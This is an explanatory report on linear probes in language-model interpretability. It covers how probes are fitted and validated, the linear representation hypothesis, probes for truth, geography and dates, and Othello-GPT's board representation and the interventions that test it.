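# Linear probes for truth, space and time in language models

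## What a linear probe measures

A linear probe is a small classifier or regression model that predicts a property of a text from the numbers a neural network computes while processing it. The probe computes only a weighted sum of these numbers and does not change the network. Researchers use probes to find out what information large language models, the systems behind chatbots, hold internally about the things their texts describe. The best-known results concern the state of a board game, the location of cities, the dates of events and the truth of statements. Researchers disagree about what a successful probe reveals about how the network works, and much of the later research is aimed at settling this case by case.

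### From text to activations

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and outputs a probability for every token that could come next. Most language models are transformers, which turn each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and then pass the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer computes something from the current vector and adds the result to it. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into a score for every token in its vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities.

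Elhage, Nanda and colleagues call this running total the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021). Each token position has its own residual stream, whose value at any layer is the original token vector plus everything the earlier layers have added. Attention heads in each layer copy information from one position to another, so the vector at a sentence's last word or closing full stop can hold information about the whole sentence. Studies of complete statements usually probe the vector at one of these positions.

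In this report, an activation is the vector at one layer and one token position. The largest model in Meta's Llama-2 family has 80 layers and vectors of 8,192 numbers, so a ten-token sentence produces 800 residual-stream activations, or about 6.5 million numbers.

Most of these numbers mean little individually. Elhage and colleagues point out that one could rotate the whole residual stream and adjust the matrices that read from it and write to it, changing the number in every slot without changing the model's behavior. So researchers look for directions in the space instead.

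### Features as directions

A feature is a property of the input that a model might represent, such as being in French, being about a woman or being true. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) calls a representation linear when each feature corresponds to a direction in activation space. An activation is then a sum of feature directions, each weighted by the strength of its feature. The features may be very complicated functions of the text, because only the step from features to activation has to be linear.

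Three dimensions are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose a model stores "true" along the direction (0.6, 0, 0.8) and "French" along (0, 1, 0), both of length 1. A text with a truth strength of 3 and a French strength of 2 has the activation

3 × (0.6, 0, 0.8) + 2 × (0, 1, 0) = (1.8, 2, 2.4).

To recover the truth strength, project the activation on the truth direction, which means multiplying the two vectors coordinate by coordinate and adding up:

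1.8 × 0.6 + 2 × 0 + 2.4 × 0.8 = 3.

The reading is 3 no matter how French the text is. An equally clear falsehood, with a strength of −3, would give −3. The answer is split between the first and third coordinates.

This works cleanly because the two directions are perpendicular. If the model had stored "French" along (0.6, 0.8, 0), the same text would have the activation (3, 1.6, 2.4) and the truth reading would be 3.72. The extra 0.72 is interference from the French feature. Elhage and colleagues showed that when each feature is rarely active, small artificial networks can store features along directions that are only roughly perpendicular. This causes some interference but leaves room for many more features than there are dimensions. They named this superposition and suspected that it also happens in large models. If so, a truth direction partly overlaps with many others, and those features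 can interfere with a probe's reading.

### The probe as an instrument

Alain and Bengio (2016) named the linear probe in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*. They worked with networks that classified images, and at each layer they fitted a linear classifier to predict the image's class from the activations. They compared the probes to thermometers placed at many points in the network, and insisted that a probe must never influence the model. Each probe tests whether a particular part of the model contains any information about a particular factor.

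A linear probe measures whether information in a layer is in a form that a weighted sum can pick out, not how much information the layer contains. Each layer works only with what the previous one passes on, so information about the input can shrink with depth but never grow. Yet in ResNet-50, an image classifier, the error of Alain and Bengio's probes fell from 99% at the input to 31% at the last block, because the form of the information had changed. They illustrate the difference with a photograph of a lion and a printout of the image file in hexadecimal code. The printout contains at least as much information, but a person can quickly recognize the lion only in the photograph.

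That is also a reason to keep the probe simple. A more powerful classifier might compute the answer itself from simpler features, or just memorise it. *Probing Classifiers*, Belinkov's (2021) critical review of the method, describes a check that Hewitt and Liang devised in 2019. They trained probes on random labels, which a probe can only memorise, and compared the results with those on real labels. Nonlinear probes tended to do nearly as well on the random labels as on the real ones, while linear probes showed a wider gap.

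Even a linear probe needs a baseline, because a good score by itself does not show that the network has learned anything. Alain and Bengio found that probe error dropped from 8% to 2% across the layers of a handwritten-digit recognition network whose weights were still random.

### With labels and without

Alain and Bengio's probes are supervised. The researcher supplies the right answer for each example, and the fitting procedure finds the weights that best reproduce those answers. The procedure is typically logistic regression for a yes-or-no property and linear regression for a quantity such as latitude. The drawback is that the probe will use anything that helps predict the labels. In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) give the example of a collection in which the French texts are mostly about men. A probe fitted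 on this collection to distinguish male from female could include some of the direction for French and would still score well on similar texts.

Training a probe for truth poses a further difficulty, because someone has to know the answers beforehand. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) introduces an unsupervised probe, contrast-consistent search (CCS), intended for questions that people cannot reliably judge. Each yes-or-no question is turned into two texts, one answering "Yes" and the other "No". CCS uses no labels, only the fact that exactly one of the two answers is correct. It searches for a direction along which the two texts in each pair receive opposite and confident scores.

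Burns and colleagues reasoned that few features other than truth would behave this way. Critics have questioned how few, which is an empirical matter. The method can also sort the texts into two groups, but it doesn't indicate which group is the true one.

### The linear representation hypothesis

Probing for directions makes most sense if models store features as directions, an assumption called the linear representation hypothesis. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) credits it to 2013 work by Mikolov and colleagues on word vectors, where taking the vector for "king", subtracting "man" and adding "woman" gives a vector close to "queen". Larger networks plausibly store features this way too, because most of the computation in a neural network consists of linear maps, so a later layer can pick up a feature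 with little computation when it lies along a direction.

Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, counted two new papers that used the phrase in 2022 and 447 in 2025. They object to how people use it. The strong version, that networks store all their features this way, has clear counterexamples. For instance, GPT-2 and Mistral 7B arrange the days of the week in a circle. The weak version, that networks store some features this way, has plenty of support but is almost impossible to refute, because its defenders can always say that a failed case is not one of those features.

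Lee and colleagues propose that every such claim should name one model, one place in it, one feature and one dataset. Older research on word vectors supports this. GloVe, one set of word vectors, scored 75% on one analogy test and under 30% on a larger one.

"Linear" also has more than one meaning, and Park and colleagues distinguish three. The differences between paired words ("king" and "queen", "man" and "woman") may all point in the same direction, a linear probe may be able to measure the concept, or adding a vector to the activation may change the concept in the output without changing other concepts. They proved that these properties occur together under a suitable definition of angle. However, as Lee and colleagues note, the proof covers only the final layer, and most experiments find the clearest linear structure in the middle of the network, where no comparable theorem applies.

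*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) also distinguishes storing features linearly from being able to recover them with a linear readout. A model could store features linearly but pack them too closely for a linear probe to recover, so a probe's failure is weak evidence that the information is missing.

### World representations or surface statistics

Much of the interest in probes comes from an older argument about what a model can learn by predicting the next word. On one view, it learns only "surface statistics", a very long list of correlations between words, without representing what the words describe. On the other, the best way to predict text is to represent whatever the text is about, and training leads models to do so. The difference matters in practice because a list of correlations may fail on text unlike the training data.

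Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, studied the question in a setting where they could check the answer. They trained a small transformer on lists of moves from the board game Othello, never showing it a board, and probed for the position of the pieces. Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, tried to extract a map of the world from Llama-2. They regard coordinates for places and dates for events as basic ingredients of a world model, but grant that a working model would also have to cover how things change and what causes what.

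Unlike location, truth is a property of statements on every subject. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, asked whether one direction separates true from false statements across different topics and sentence forms. They built their main datasets from simple, uncontroversial statements of fact, and took more varied and sometimes ambiguous statements from earlier work as a harder test. Many of the simple statements are about which country a city is in, but the probe predicts only whether the statement is true, not where the city is. Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, used questions that invite common misconceptions, and tried to make a model's answers more truthful by shifting its activations.

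The names are easy to mix up. Kenneth Li is the first author of both the Othello paper and the one on truthful answers, and later papers often cite either one as "Li et al. 2023". Tegmark is the second author of two studies that appeared in 2023 and were published at conferences in 2024, so later papers cite them with either year.

| Work | What the probe predicts | Network | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|
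| Li, Hopkins and colleagues | Black, white or empty for each Othello square | Othello-GPT | Yes |
| Nanda and colleagues | The same squares as "mine", "yours" or empty | Othello-GPT | Yes |
| Gurnee and Tegmark | Latitude and longitude; dates | Llama-2, Pythia | Yes |
| Marks and Tegmark | Truth of simple factual statements | LLaMA-2 | Mostly |
| Li, Patel and colleagues | Truthfulness of answers to questions | LLaMA-7B | Mostly |
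| Burns and colleagues | Which of two opposite answers is correct | Six models, including T5 and GPT-J | No |

### Decodable and used

A linear probe measures whether information can be read from a model's activations with a linear function, which doesn't show that the model uses that information. Similarly, an expert might be able to tell from the slant of the letters and the smeared ink on a handwritten envelope that the sender is left-handed, but the post office's sorting machine uses the postcode, and the letter would arrive at the same house if a right-handed person had written it.

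Activations can contain information that the model doesn't use. A property is decodable when a probe can recover it from the activations, but the model uses the property only if it affects the output. Belinkov attributes this gap to the fact that the model and the probe are trained separately, and the probe's accuracy has no connection to what the model does next.

In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) built training sets in which a grammatical property, such as verb tense or subject number, had the same value in every example, so it could not help with the task. Probes recovered the property from models trained on these sets about as well as from models whose task required it.

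A transformer can carry information it does not use, because what a layer adds to the residual stream stays there unless a later layer removes it. Gurnee and Tegmark also observe that a model has to prepare for any continuation. It may store a city's location in case the text turns to travel, but not use it in a sentence about the city's football club. Whether a model uses a feature can therefore depend on the task.

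A supervised probe may read out information that the model does not store. In an example from Gurnee and Tegmark, a model might have a separate direction for each country but no representation of where the countries are. A latitude probe could learn each country's latitude entirely from its training labels and use it as the weight on that country's direction. It would then predict that latitude for every city in the country.

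High accuracy on familiar data doesn't rule out that the map was created in training the probe, or that the model doesn't use the information the probe finds. Testing the probe on new kinds of data helps with the first problem but not the second, because unused information may be just as readable there. To find out whether the model uses the information, researchers have to intervene by changing the activation along the probe's direction while the model is running, then checking whether the output changes as expected for that concept.

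## How supervised probes are fitted and which direction they choose

An intervention needs a direction to push activations along, and different ways of fitting a probe can produce very different directions from the same activations. The methods share most steps. A researcher runs labelled texts through the model and saves one or more activations from each, always from the same layer and the same kind of token. The researcher then fits the probe's weights on part of this collection and tests them on the rest.

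### Labels and held-out data

A good dataset contains few clues to the labels apart from the property being probed. For every city in their main dataset, Marks and Tegmark wrote one true statement and one false one, such as "The city of Baghdad is in China". They chose the false countries at random, so that each country appeared about as often in false statements as in true ones. Otherwise a probe could score well by learning that sentences ending in "China" are usually true.

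Marks and Tegmark fitted each probe on a random 80% of the statements and tested it on the other 20%. A random split is not enough when the examples come in related groups. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) probed activations from two models as they reasoned step by step through 9,120 questions. They labeled each activation by whether copying it into a second run, where the model had to answer immediately, made the answer correct. Each question supplied about 200 activations, many of them very similar. If activations from the same question had been in both the training and test data, the probe could have scored well by recognizing the question. Mehrafarin and Konstas therefore divided the questions into five parts and scored each part with a probe fitted on the other four.

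In Llama 3.1 8B, only 17% of the copied activations led to a correct answer, so a probe that always predicted failure would have been right 83% of the time. The probes were therefore trained on equal numbers of successes and failures, and evaluated by AUROC instead of accuracy. AUROC is the probability that a probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one. A probe that guesses at random scores 0.5, and one that ranks nearly every pair backwards scores close to 0.

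### Choosing a layer and a token

Many researchers fit a probe at every layer and compare the results. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, used a quicker measure, the variance between the groups of true and false statements divided by the variance within each group. This ratio peaked at layer 12 in Llama-3.1-8B. In the older Llama-2-7B, it peaked only for statements about the meaning of Spanish words, and true and false statements on other topics hardly separated at any layer.

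When a model separates the groups, the exact layer may not matter much. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions Within and Across Language Models?*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) fixed one layer in advance for each of three models, a little under halfway through the network. When they later tried ten depths, the average AUROC at the chosen layer was within 0.004 of the best.

Choosing the token takes more thought because information in these models flows only from earlier positions to later ones. In "The city of Chicago is in Canada.", the activation at "Chicago" can't encode whether the statement is true, since the country comes later. The whole claim is available only from the last word onward.

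Marks and Tegmark used patching to find out which positions matter. They asked Llama-2-13B to label the statement about Chicago as true or false, then repeated the run many times, each time replacing one activation with its counterpart from a run about Toronto, which is in Canada. The replacement moved the answer towards "true" in three places: at the city's name, at the last word and full stop of the statement, and at the end of the prompt, just before the answer. The activations at the name probably encode which city it is, and those at the end of the prompt already encode the answer. The last word and the full stop are identical in both runs, so any difference between their activations must come from earlier in the sentence. Marks and Tegmark guessed that the model stores the truth of the statement there, and used the activations at the full stop.

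Another advantage of the full stop over the last word is that it is the same token in every statement. When Marks and Tegmark took activations from the last word, the largest differences between activations sometimes reflected the word itself. For example, all the sentences ending in "China" formed one cluster, whether they were true or not.

Other researchers have also found that models collect information at punctuation marks. Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, call this the summarization motif. They had a model classify film reviews as positive or negative while they removed the direction for sentiment from its activations. Removing it everywhere eliminated 76% of the model's above-chance accuracy, and removing it only at commas eliminated 36%, although a comma expresses no sentiment. Gurnee and Tegmark normally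 read the last token of a name, but they got clearly better dates for newspaper headlines by adding a full stop and reading that. In Llama-2-70B, however, Marks and Tegmark saw the pattern for statements about cities but not for Spanish translations.

### The formulas

Researchers usually center the activations before fitting by subtracting their mean, so that the probe uses only differences between texts. Mehrafarin and Konstas also divided each coordinate by its standard deviation, which keeps a few coordinates with large values from dominating.

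**Logistic regression** turns a weighted sum into a probability:

p(x) = σ(w · x + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Here x is the activation, w holds the weights and b is a constant, which Marks and Tegmark leave out because they center their data. The fitting procedure looks for the weights that minimise

the average of −log(probability given to the correct label) + (α/2)‖w‖².

If the probe gives the correct label a probability of 0.9, that example adds 0.11 to the first term. A probability of 0.1 adds 2.30, so the term penalises confident mistakes heavily. The second term penalises large weights. Activations have thousands of coordinates, and when there are fewer texts than coordinates, some direction will almost always separate the training examples perfectly. The weights would then grow indefinitely without the penalty. Researchers choose α by trying several values on parts of the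 training data, never on the test data.

**The mass-mean probe** needs no search. Its direction θ runs from the mean activation of the false examples, μ⁻, to the mean of the true ones, μ⁺:

θ = μ⁺ − μ⁻ and p(x) = σ(θ · x).

**The covariance-corrected form** also takes into account how the activations spread out within each class:

p(x) = σ(θᵀ Σ⁻¹ x).

Σ is the within-class covariance matrix, which records how much each coordinate varies around its class mean and which coordinates vary together. Multiplying by its inverse gives less weight to directions in which examples of the same class differ a lot. This method is called linear discriminant analysis, and Fisher introduced it in 1936. Marks and Tegmark proved that, with unlimited data, logistic regression chooses the same direction, Σ⁻¹θ, if both classes are Gaussian with the same covariance.

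With fewer examples than coordinates, Σ has no inverse, so Sadeghi and Becker add a constant λ to its diagonal. This gives a family of directions, (Σ + λI)⁻¹θ, where I is the identity matrix. A very large λ gives the mass-mean direction, and a smaller one applies more of the correction.

**Ridge regression** is the usual choice for a quantity such as latitude or a date:

W = (AᵀA + λI)⁻¹AᵀY.

The matrix A holds the model's activations, with one row for each text and one column for each coordinate of the activation vector. The matrix Y holds the correct values, with two columns when the targets are latitude and longitude. The probe's weights minimise the squared error of its predictions plus λ times the sum of the squared weights. Gurnee and Tegmark chose λ by testing how well each training example was predicted by a probe fitted to all the others.

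The ridge regression formula resembles the previous one because AᵀY points along θ when the activations are centered and Y contains +1 for true statements and −1 for an equal number of false ones. Under these conditions, ridge regression gives one of the directions in Sadeghi and Becker's family.

### Why the best classifier can point away from the feature

Suppose activations have only two coordinates. Truth shifts them along (1, 0), by +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones. An unrelated feature, say the length of the statement, lies along (0.6, 0.8) and has a variance of 9. Each coordinate also has random noise with a variance of 0.04. True and false statements are equally long on average, so the class means are (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and the mass-mean probe finds the direction of truth exactly.

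It is still a poor classifier because the two features are not perpendicular, so a reading along (1, 0) includes 0.6 times the length feature. The table shows what happens when the length feature is 3 or −3, ignoring noise.

| Statement | Length feature | Activation | Reading along (1, 0) | Reading along (0.8, −0.6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 3 | (2.8, 2.4) | 2.8 | 0.8 |
| True | −3 | (−0.8, −2.4) | −0.8 | 0.8 |
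| False | 3 | (0.8, 2.4) | 0.8 | −0.8 |
| False | −3 | (−2.8, −2.4) | −2.8 | −0.8 |

Along (1, 0), the short true statement gets a lower reading than the long false one. The direction (0.8, −0.6) is perpendicular to the length feature, so length doesn't affect the reading. It picks up only 80% of the truth signal, but with almost no interference. If length and noise follow normal distributions, a threshold at zero classifies 71% of statements correctly along (1, 0) and over 99.9% along (0.8, −0.6).

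The covariance correction finds the better classifier. The within-class covariance matrix has the rows (3.28, 4.32) and (4.32, 5.80), and

Σ⁻¹ (1, 0) = (16.0, −11.9).

Scaled to length 1, this is (0.80, −0.60), about 37 degrees from the direction of truth. The angle would shrink to 16 degrees if the noise also had a variance of 9, because cancelling the length feature would then help less. Adding λ to the diagonal has the same effect as adding noise, so a larger λ moves the probe closer to the difference in means.

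Marks and Tegmark use a similar picture to explain how logistic regression can miss a feature's direction even when no other feature in the data is correlated with it. They apply the covariance correction only when the test statements come from the same dataset as the training statements, because the tilt depends on which other features vary. Suppose length hardly varies in a second collection, but a third feature along (0.6, −0.8) has a variance of 9. The tilted probe then picks up 0.96 times that feature and sorts only about 61% of the statements correctly, while the mass-mean probe stays at 71%.

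The mass-mean probe, however, picks up any difference between the averages of the two groups, even one unrelated to truth. If the true statements averaged +1 on the length feature and the false ones −1, the class means would differ by (3.2, 1.6), and the probe would point 27 degrees away from the direction of truth.

### Weights and patterns

Neuroscientists ran into the same problem with brain recordings. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) describes a case with two measurement channels. The first picks up a brain signal mixed with the patient's heartbeat, and the second picks up only the heartbeat. Subtracting the second channel from the first best recovers the brain signal, so the best classifier has the weights (1, −1). Haufe and colleagues imagine a surgeon using such weights as a map of the brain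 to decide where to cut. From the weights (1, −1), the surgeon would wrongly conclude that the signal is equally strong at both places.

They distinguish a filter, the weights that extract a signal from the data, from a pattern, which shows how strongly the signal appears in each channel. A brain-computer interface for a paralysed patient needs a good filter, but the surgeon needs the pattern. For a single linear probe with weights w, the pattern is proportional to

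Σₓ w,

where Σₓ is the covariance matrix of all the data, with both classes together. This amounts to measuring how each channel varies with the probe's output. In the example with truth and length, the weights (0.8, −0.6) give the pattern (0.83, −0.02), which is almost exactly the direction of truth. The conversion can't repair a bad probe, though. If the probe measures something that merely accompanies truth in the data, the result is the pattern of that other thing.

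A probe's filter, meaning its weights, can differ from its pattern much more in language models than in the two-dimensional example. Mehrafarin and Konstas compared the two for 150 logistic regression probes and found a median cosine of 0.30 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.23 in Qwen 2.5 7B, or angles of roughly 73 and 77 degrees. The pattern pointed in almost the same direction as the difference in class means, with a median cosine of 0.99. The weights were also less stable than the difference in means. For each probe, they fitted five versions on different parts of the data and compared the two least similar. The median cosine for the weights was 0.82 in Llama and 0.84 in Qwen, compared with 0.99 for the difference in means.

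Sadeghi and Becker measured how much the correction improves accuracy, using directions for truthful answers and for positive reviews in three models. On held-out examples, the best classifiers in their family reached an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the plain difference in means. The correction should help most when the test texts come from the same sources as the training texts, as they did here.

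Logistic regression and the difference in means sometimes give almost the same direction. In the first layer of GPT-2 small, Tigges and colleagues found that the two methods' sentiment directions had a cosine similarity of 0.991. Their training sentences all followed one template and differed only in a few emotional words, so there was probably little unrelated variation for logistic regression to cancel.

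### What the probe could have learned by itself

Researchers have several ways to check whether a high score comes from the activations or from the flexibility of the probe.

One check is to probe an untrained copy of the network. Bao and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B random weights and fitted four kinds of probe on statements about which class an animal belongs to. The AUROCs were between 0.50 and 0.58, compared with 1.0 for all four probes on the trained model. Training must therefore have added something to the activations that separates these statements, though it could be something other than truth, such as how often the names of the animal and the class occur together. Probes did much better on Alain and Bengio's untrained digit network, perhaps because the pixels already contain the digit's shape, whereas the letters of a sentence about animals don't show whether it is true.

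Researchers can also check a probe by using random labels, but what this check detects depends on how they assign the labels. If every example gets its own random label, no probe can predict the labels of new examples better than chance, so a higher score suggests a leak between training and test data. This is a weak test of memorisation, because memorising the training labels doesn't help the probe with new examples.

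Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, solved this by giving random labels to words instead of to individual examples. They probed ELMo, a 2018 language model, for parts of speech. For the control task, they randomly assigned each word in the vocabulary one of 45 tags, which it kept in every sentence. A probe can succeed at this task only by identifying the word from its activation and learning its tag. They define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

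| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Parts of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network, one hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Same network, 10 hidden units instead of 1,000 | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The nonlinear probe's extra 0.1 points on the real task could easily come from its greater ability to memorise, though the linear probe also memorised a good deal. A smaller hidden layer or a well-chosen penalty on the weights helped, but dropout, then the most popular way of constraining nonlinear probes, did not reliably help.

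Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but its selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that words are easier to identify from the first layer, which helps a probe that memorises.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that control tasks are not a fair comparison because they are unlike real language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb depending on the sentence, but a control task always gives it the same tag, so the ideal model for the task is a pure memoriser. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes measuring the number of bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who already has the activations. This number depends on how hard the task is to learn as well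 as on the final accuracy, so it is higher when a probe has to memorise thousands of arbitrary tags.

A good control targets the most likely shortcut in the data. For Mehrafarin and Konstas this was position, because activations from early in the reasoning led to correct answers more often than later ones. They shuffled the labels among activations at the same position, which preserved each position's success rate but removed any other link between activations and labels. In Llama 3.1 8B, probes trained on the shuffled labels averaged an AUROC of 0.55, compared with 0.84 for the real probes, so position explains only a small part of the result. On causal judgement questions in Qwen 2.5 7B, however, the real probe failed, scoring 0.52, only 0.04 above its control.

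Gurnee and Tegmark limited the probe's capacity directly, because a linear probe with 4,096 to 8,192 weights for each number it predicts has plenty of room to memorise. They projected the activations onto their largest principal components, the directions in which the activations vary most, and fitted probes with a hundredth to a thousandth as many weights. These probes needed far fewer components to put places and events in roughly the right order than to predict exact coordinates and dates. Gurnee and Tegmark take this as evidence that space and time are prominent in the activations, and that the full probe needs its remaining weights mainly to convert the model's own scale into degrees and years. However, the test could miss a feature that the model relies on if that feature varies too little to appear among the largest components.

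"Language Models Represent Space and Time" compared linear probes with small neural networks of 256 hidden units. In Llama-2-70B, the network explained 92.6% of the variance in the locations of places around the world, and the linear probe explained 91.1%. For places in New York City, the network explained 31.2% and the linear probe 35.9%. If the network had scored much higher, either the linear probe was missing information or the network was working out the answer itself. The similar scores mean that a weighted sum of the model's activations is enough, though they don't rule out the possibility that the probe assembled its map from country labels.

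## Board positions in a model trained on Othello moves

A latitude probe might build its map from country labels, which is hard to rule out because nobody knows everything a language model learned from its training text. A board game avoids most of this difficulty because its rules determine the correct position after any list of moves, so researchers can calculate that position and compare it with the probe's output.

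### The game and the model

Two people play Othello on an 8-by-8 board, with discs that are black on one side and white on the other. Four discs fill the center squares at the start, and black moves first. A player must place a disc on an empty square so that it traps at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between itself and another of the player's discs. The player then turns the trapped discs over. A player with no such move passes.

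A list of moves shows directly which squares are occupied, because discs never leave the board. Their colors are much harder to work out. One move can flip discs on the far side of the board, and a disc can change color many times in a game.

Li and colleagues trained their transformer, Othello-GPT, only on lists of moves. It has 8 layers, activations of 512 numbers and a vocabulary of 60 tokens, one for each square except the four in the center. The tokens started as random vectors, so nothing in the input showed that C4 is next to B4. The training data were 20 million games in which a program chose every move at random from the legal ones. The best prediction divides the probability equally among the legal moves, so the model could learn to play legally but not to play well.

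On games held back from training, the model's top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% for an untrained copy. To check that the model had not just memorised games, Li and colleagues trained another copy without any games that open with C5, one of the four possible first moves. Its error rate on unseen games was 0.02%. A version trained on only about 140,000 championship games predicted illegal moves 5.17% of the time.

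### Probing for black and white

For each square, Li and colleagues fitted a probe that classified it as black, white or empty from the activation at the latest move. They tried linear probes and small neural networks with one hidden layer.

| Probe | Lowest error, trained model | Error, untrained model |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 20.4% | 27–29% |
| Nonlinear | 1.7% | 25–26% |

The linear result is even weaker than it looks, because about half of the squares are empty on average over a game, and empty squares are easy to identify. A probe that identified every empty square and guessed the color of the others at random would be wrong only about a quarter of the time.

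The nonlinear probe was hardly better than the linear one on the untrained network, so its flexibility alone doesn't explain why it succeeded on the trained network. Li and colleagues concluded that the model represents the board, but in an essentially nonlinear way.

### Mine and yours

This looked like a counterexample to the linear representation hypothesis. Nanda reports in *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation* that Chris Olah had expected the nonlinear probe to be calculating the board from simpler features stored linearly, while Martin Wattenberg, an author of the Othello paper, had thought the representation really was nonlinear.

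Nanda found the simpler features after noticing neurons that were active on every other move. One of them seemed to respond when C0 was empty, the opponent had a disc on D1, and the player to move had a disc on E2, whether black or white was to move. (Nanda letters the rows and numbers the columns from 0.) These three squares lie on a diagonal, so this pattern makes C0 a legal move.

Othello-GPT predicts moves for both players, and swapping the color of every disc would turn black's legal moves into white's. If the model labels discs as "mine" and "yours" from the point of view of the player to move, one set of rules works for both players.

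Nanda and colleagues fitted linear probes to these new labels. Accuracy rose through the layers from 90.9% to 99.6%, while linear probes for black and white never exceeded 75.0% in the same tests. Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, trained their own models and got nearly the same results, with 99.5% for ownership and 75.8% for color.

Both groups also found attention heads that are consistent with this account. Some attend only to earlier moves by the player whose turn it is, and others only to the opponent's moves.

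The color of a disc depends on two facts, whose turn it is and who owns the disc:

| Player to move | Owner of the disc | Color |
|---|---|---|
| Black | Mine | Black |
| Black | Yours | White |
| White | Mine | White |
| White | Yours | Black |

This relationship is called an exclusive-or, and no weighted sum can compute it. Let t be 1 when black is to move and −1 when white is, and let m be 1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours". Suppose that a linear probe calculates the score

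a·t + c·m + b

and answers "black" when the score is positive and "white" when it is negative. To get the two black rows right, both a + c + b and −a − c + b must be positive. Their sum is 2b, so b must be positive. To get the two white rows right, a − c + b and −a + c + b must both be negative. Their sum is also 2b, so b must be negative as well, which is impossible.

The model could have avoided the problem by storing color along a separate direction, but the linear color probes' poor results suggest it did not. A network with a hidden layer can compute an exclusive-or, and Nanda suspects that the nonlinear probe did so. If so, the probe was doing part of the calculation itself. Nanda also fitted linear probes only on positions where one particular color was to move. These probes were nearly perfect, and they worked reasonably well on the other player's turns once their answers were reversed.

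*How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) tested whether a simple shortcut could produce a high score for ownership. The shortcut predicts the board from a record of who last placed a disc on each square and how long ago, without working out any flips. It was right about 80% of the time for color and 81% for ownership. On the same positions, a linear probe of the model's activations reached only 74% for color but 99% for ownership, which closed 92% of the gap between the shortcut's ownership score and a perfect one. The ownership probe's advantage therefore comes mostly from capturing the effect of the flips, which is the hard part of tracking the board.

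A linear probe can therefore fail because the researcher chose the wrong target. Black and white are the obvious labels to a person looking at the board, but Nanda and colleagues warn against "projecting our preconceptions" onto a model.

Choosing new labels after a probe fails is risky, because a researcher with enough freedom can make many things look linear. Nanda and colleagues imagine a model that calculates gravity and has a neuron for the square of the distance between two objects. Someone looking for distance would call this representation nonlinear, even though it is linear in the squared distance. The new labels therefore need support beyond the probe's accuracy, and for Othello, interventions provide it.

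### Editing the board

Li and colleagues intervened by gradient editing. They ran the model on an unfinished game, picked one square and decided what it should hold instead, for example a black disc on E6 in place of a white one. Then they repeatedly adjusted the activation x at the latest move to make the nonlinear probe report the altered board, B′:

x ← x − α · ∂L(p(x), B′)/∂x.

Here p(x) is the probe's prediction, L measures how far that prediction is from the altered board, and α sets the size of each step. Each step changes the activation and keeps the probe's weights fixed, which is the reverse of fitting a probe.

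Li and colleagues repeated the edit at every layer from the fourth to the last because one edit was not enough. Later layers also draw on activations at earlier moves, which still reflect the original game, and in one example the next layer restored the original disc.

If the model uses the board state that the probe decodes, it should now predict moves that are legal on the altered board. For a board with N legal moves, Li and colleagues took the model's N most probable moves and counted the illegal moves among them plus the legal moves missing from them. Each illegal move counts twice because it takes the place of a legal one.

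Nanda and colleagues ran the same test with plain vector addition. To change a disc's owner or remove it, they added a multiple of the linear probe's direction for "mine", "yours" or "empty" on that square:

x ← x + α · d.

They did this at each layer. The table shows the average number of errors over 1,000 cases.

| Change to the board | No intervention | Gradient editing | Vector addition |
|---|---|---|---|
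| Flip a disc | 2.72 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Remove a disc | 2.73 | 0.11 | 0.02 |

Errors come in pairs, so an average of 0.12 means that at most 6 cases in 100 contained any errors. Li and colleagues also tried boards that no legal game can reach, and the average fell from 2.59 errors to 0.06. Memorised positions could not explain this, since no training game contained such a board.

Vector addition is the more convincing of the two methods. Gradient descent can change an activation in thousands of ways, and Nanda worried that such a powerful method might push the model far from its normal operation. Vector addition fixes the direction in advance, leaving only the size of the change and the layers to choose. Its success shows that the model uses these directions and that their labels are roughly correct.

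Nanda and colleagues also fitted linear probes that detect which discs the latest move flipped. Subtracting the "flipped" direction for one of these discs should make the model treat it as though it had not changed sides. This reduced the average number of errors from 1.69 to 0.49, a weaker effect than editing ownership directly.

### Decodable boards that have no effect

Hazineh and colleagues found that a model does not always use the board position that a probe can read from it. They trained models of several sizes, the smallest with one layer and one attention head, which still predicted legal moves about 95% of the time. Linear probes could read much of the board from the one-layer models, but editing this representation did not change the predicted moves as expected, whereas a model with four layers and one head did use its board representation.

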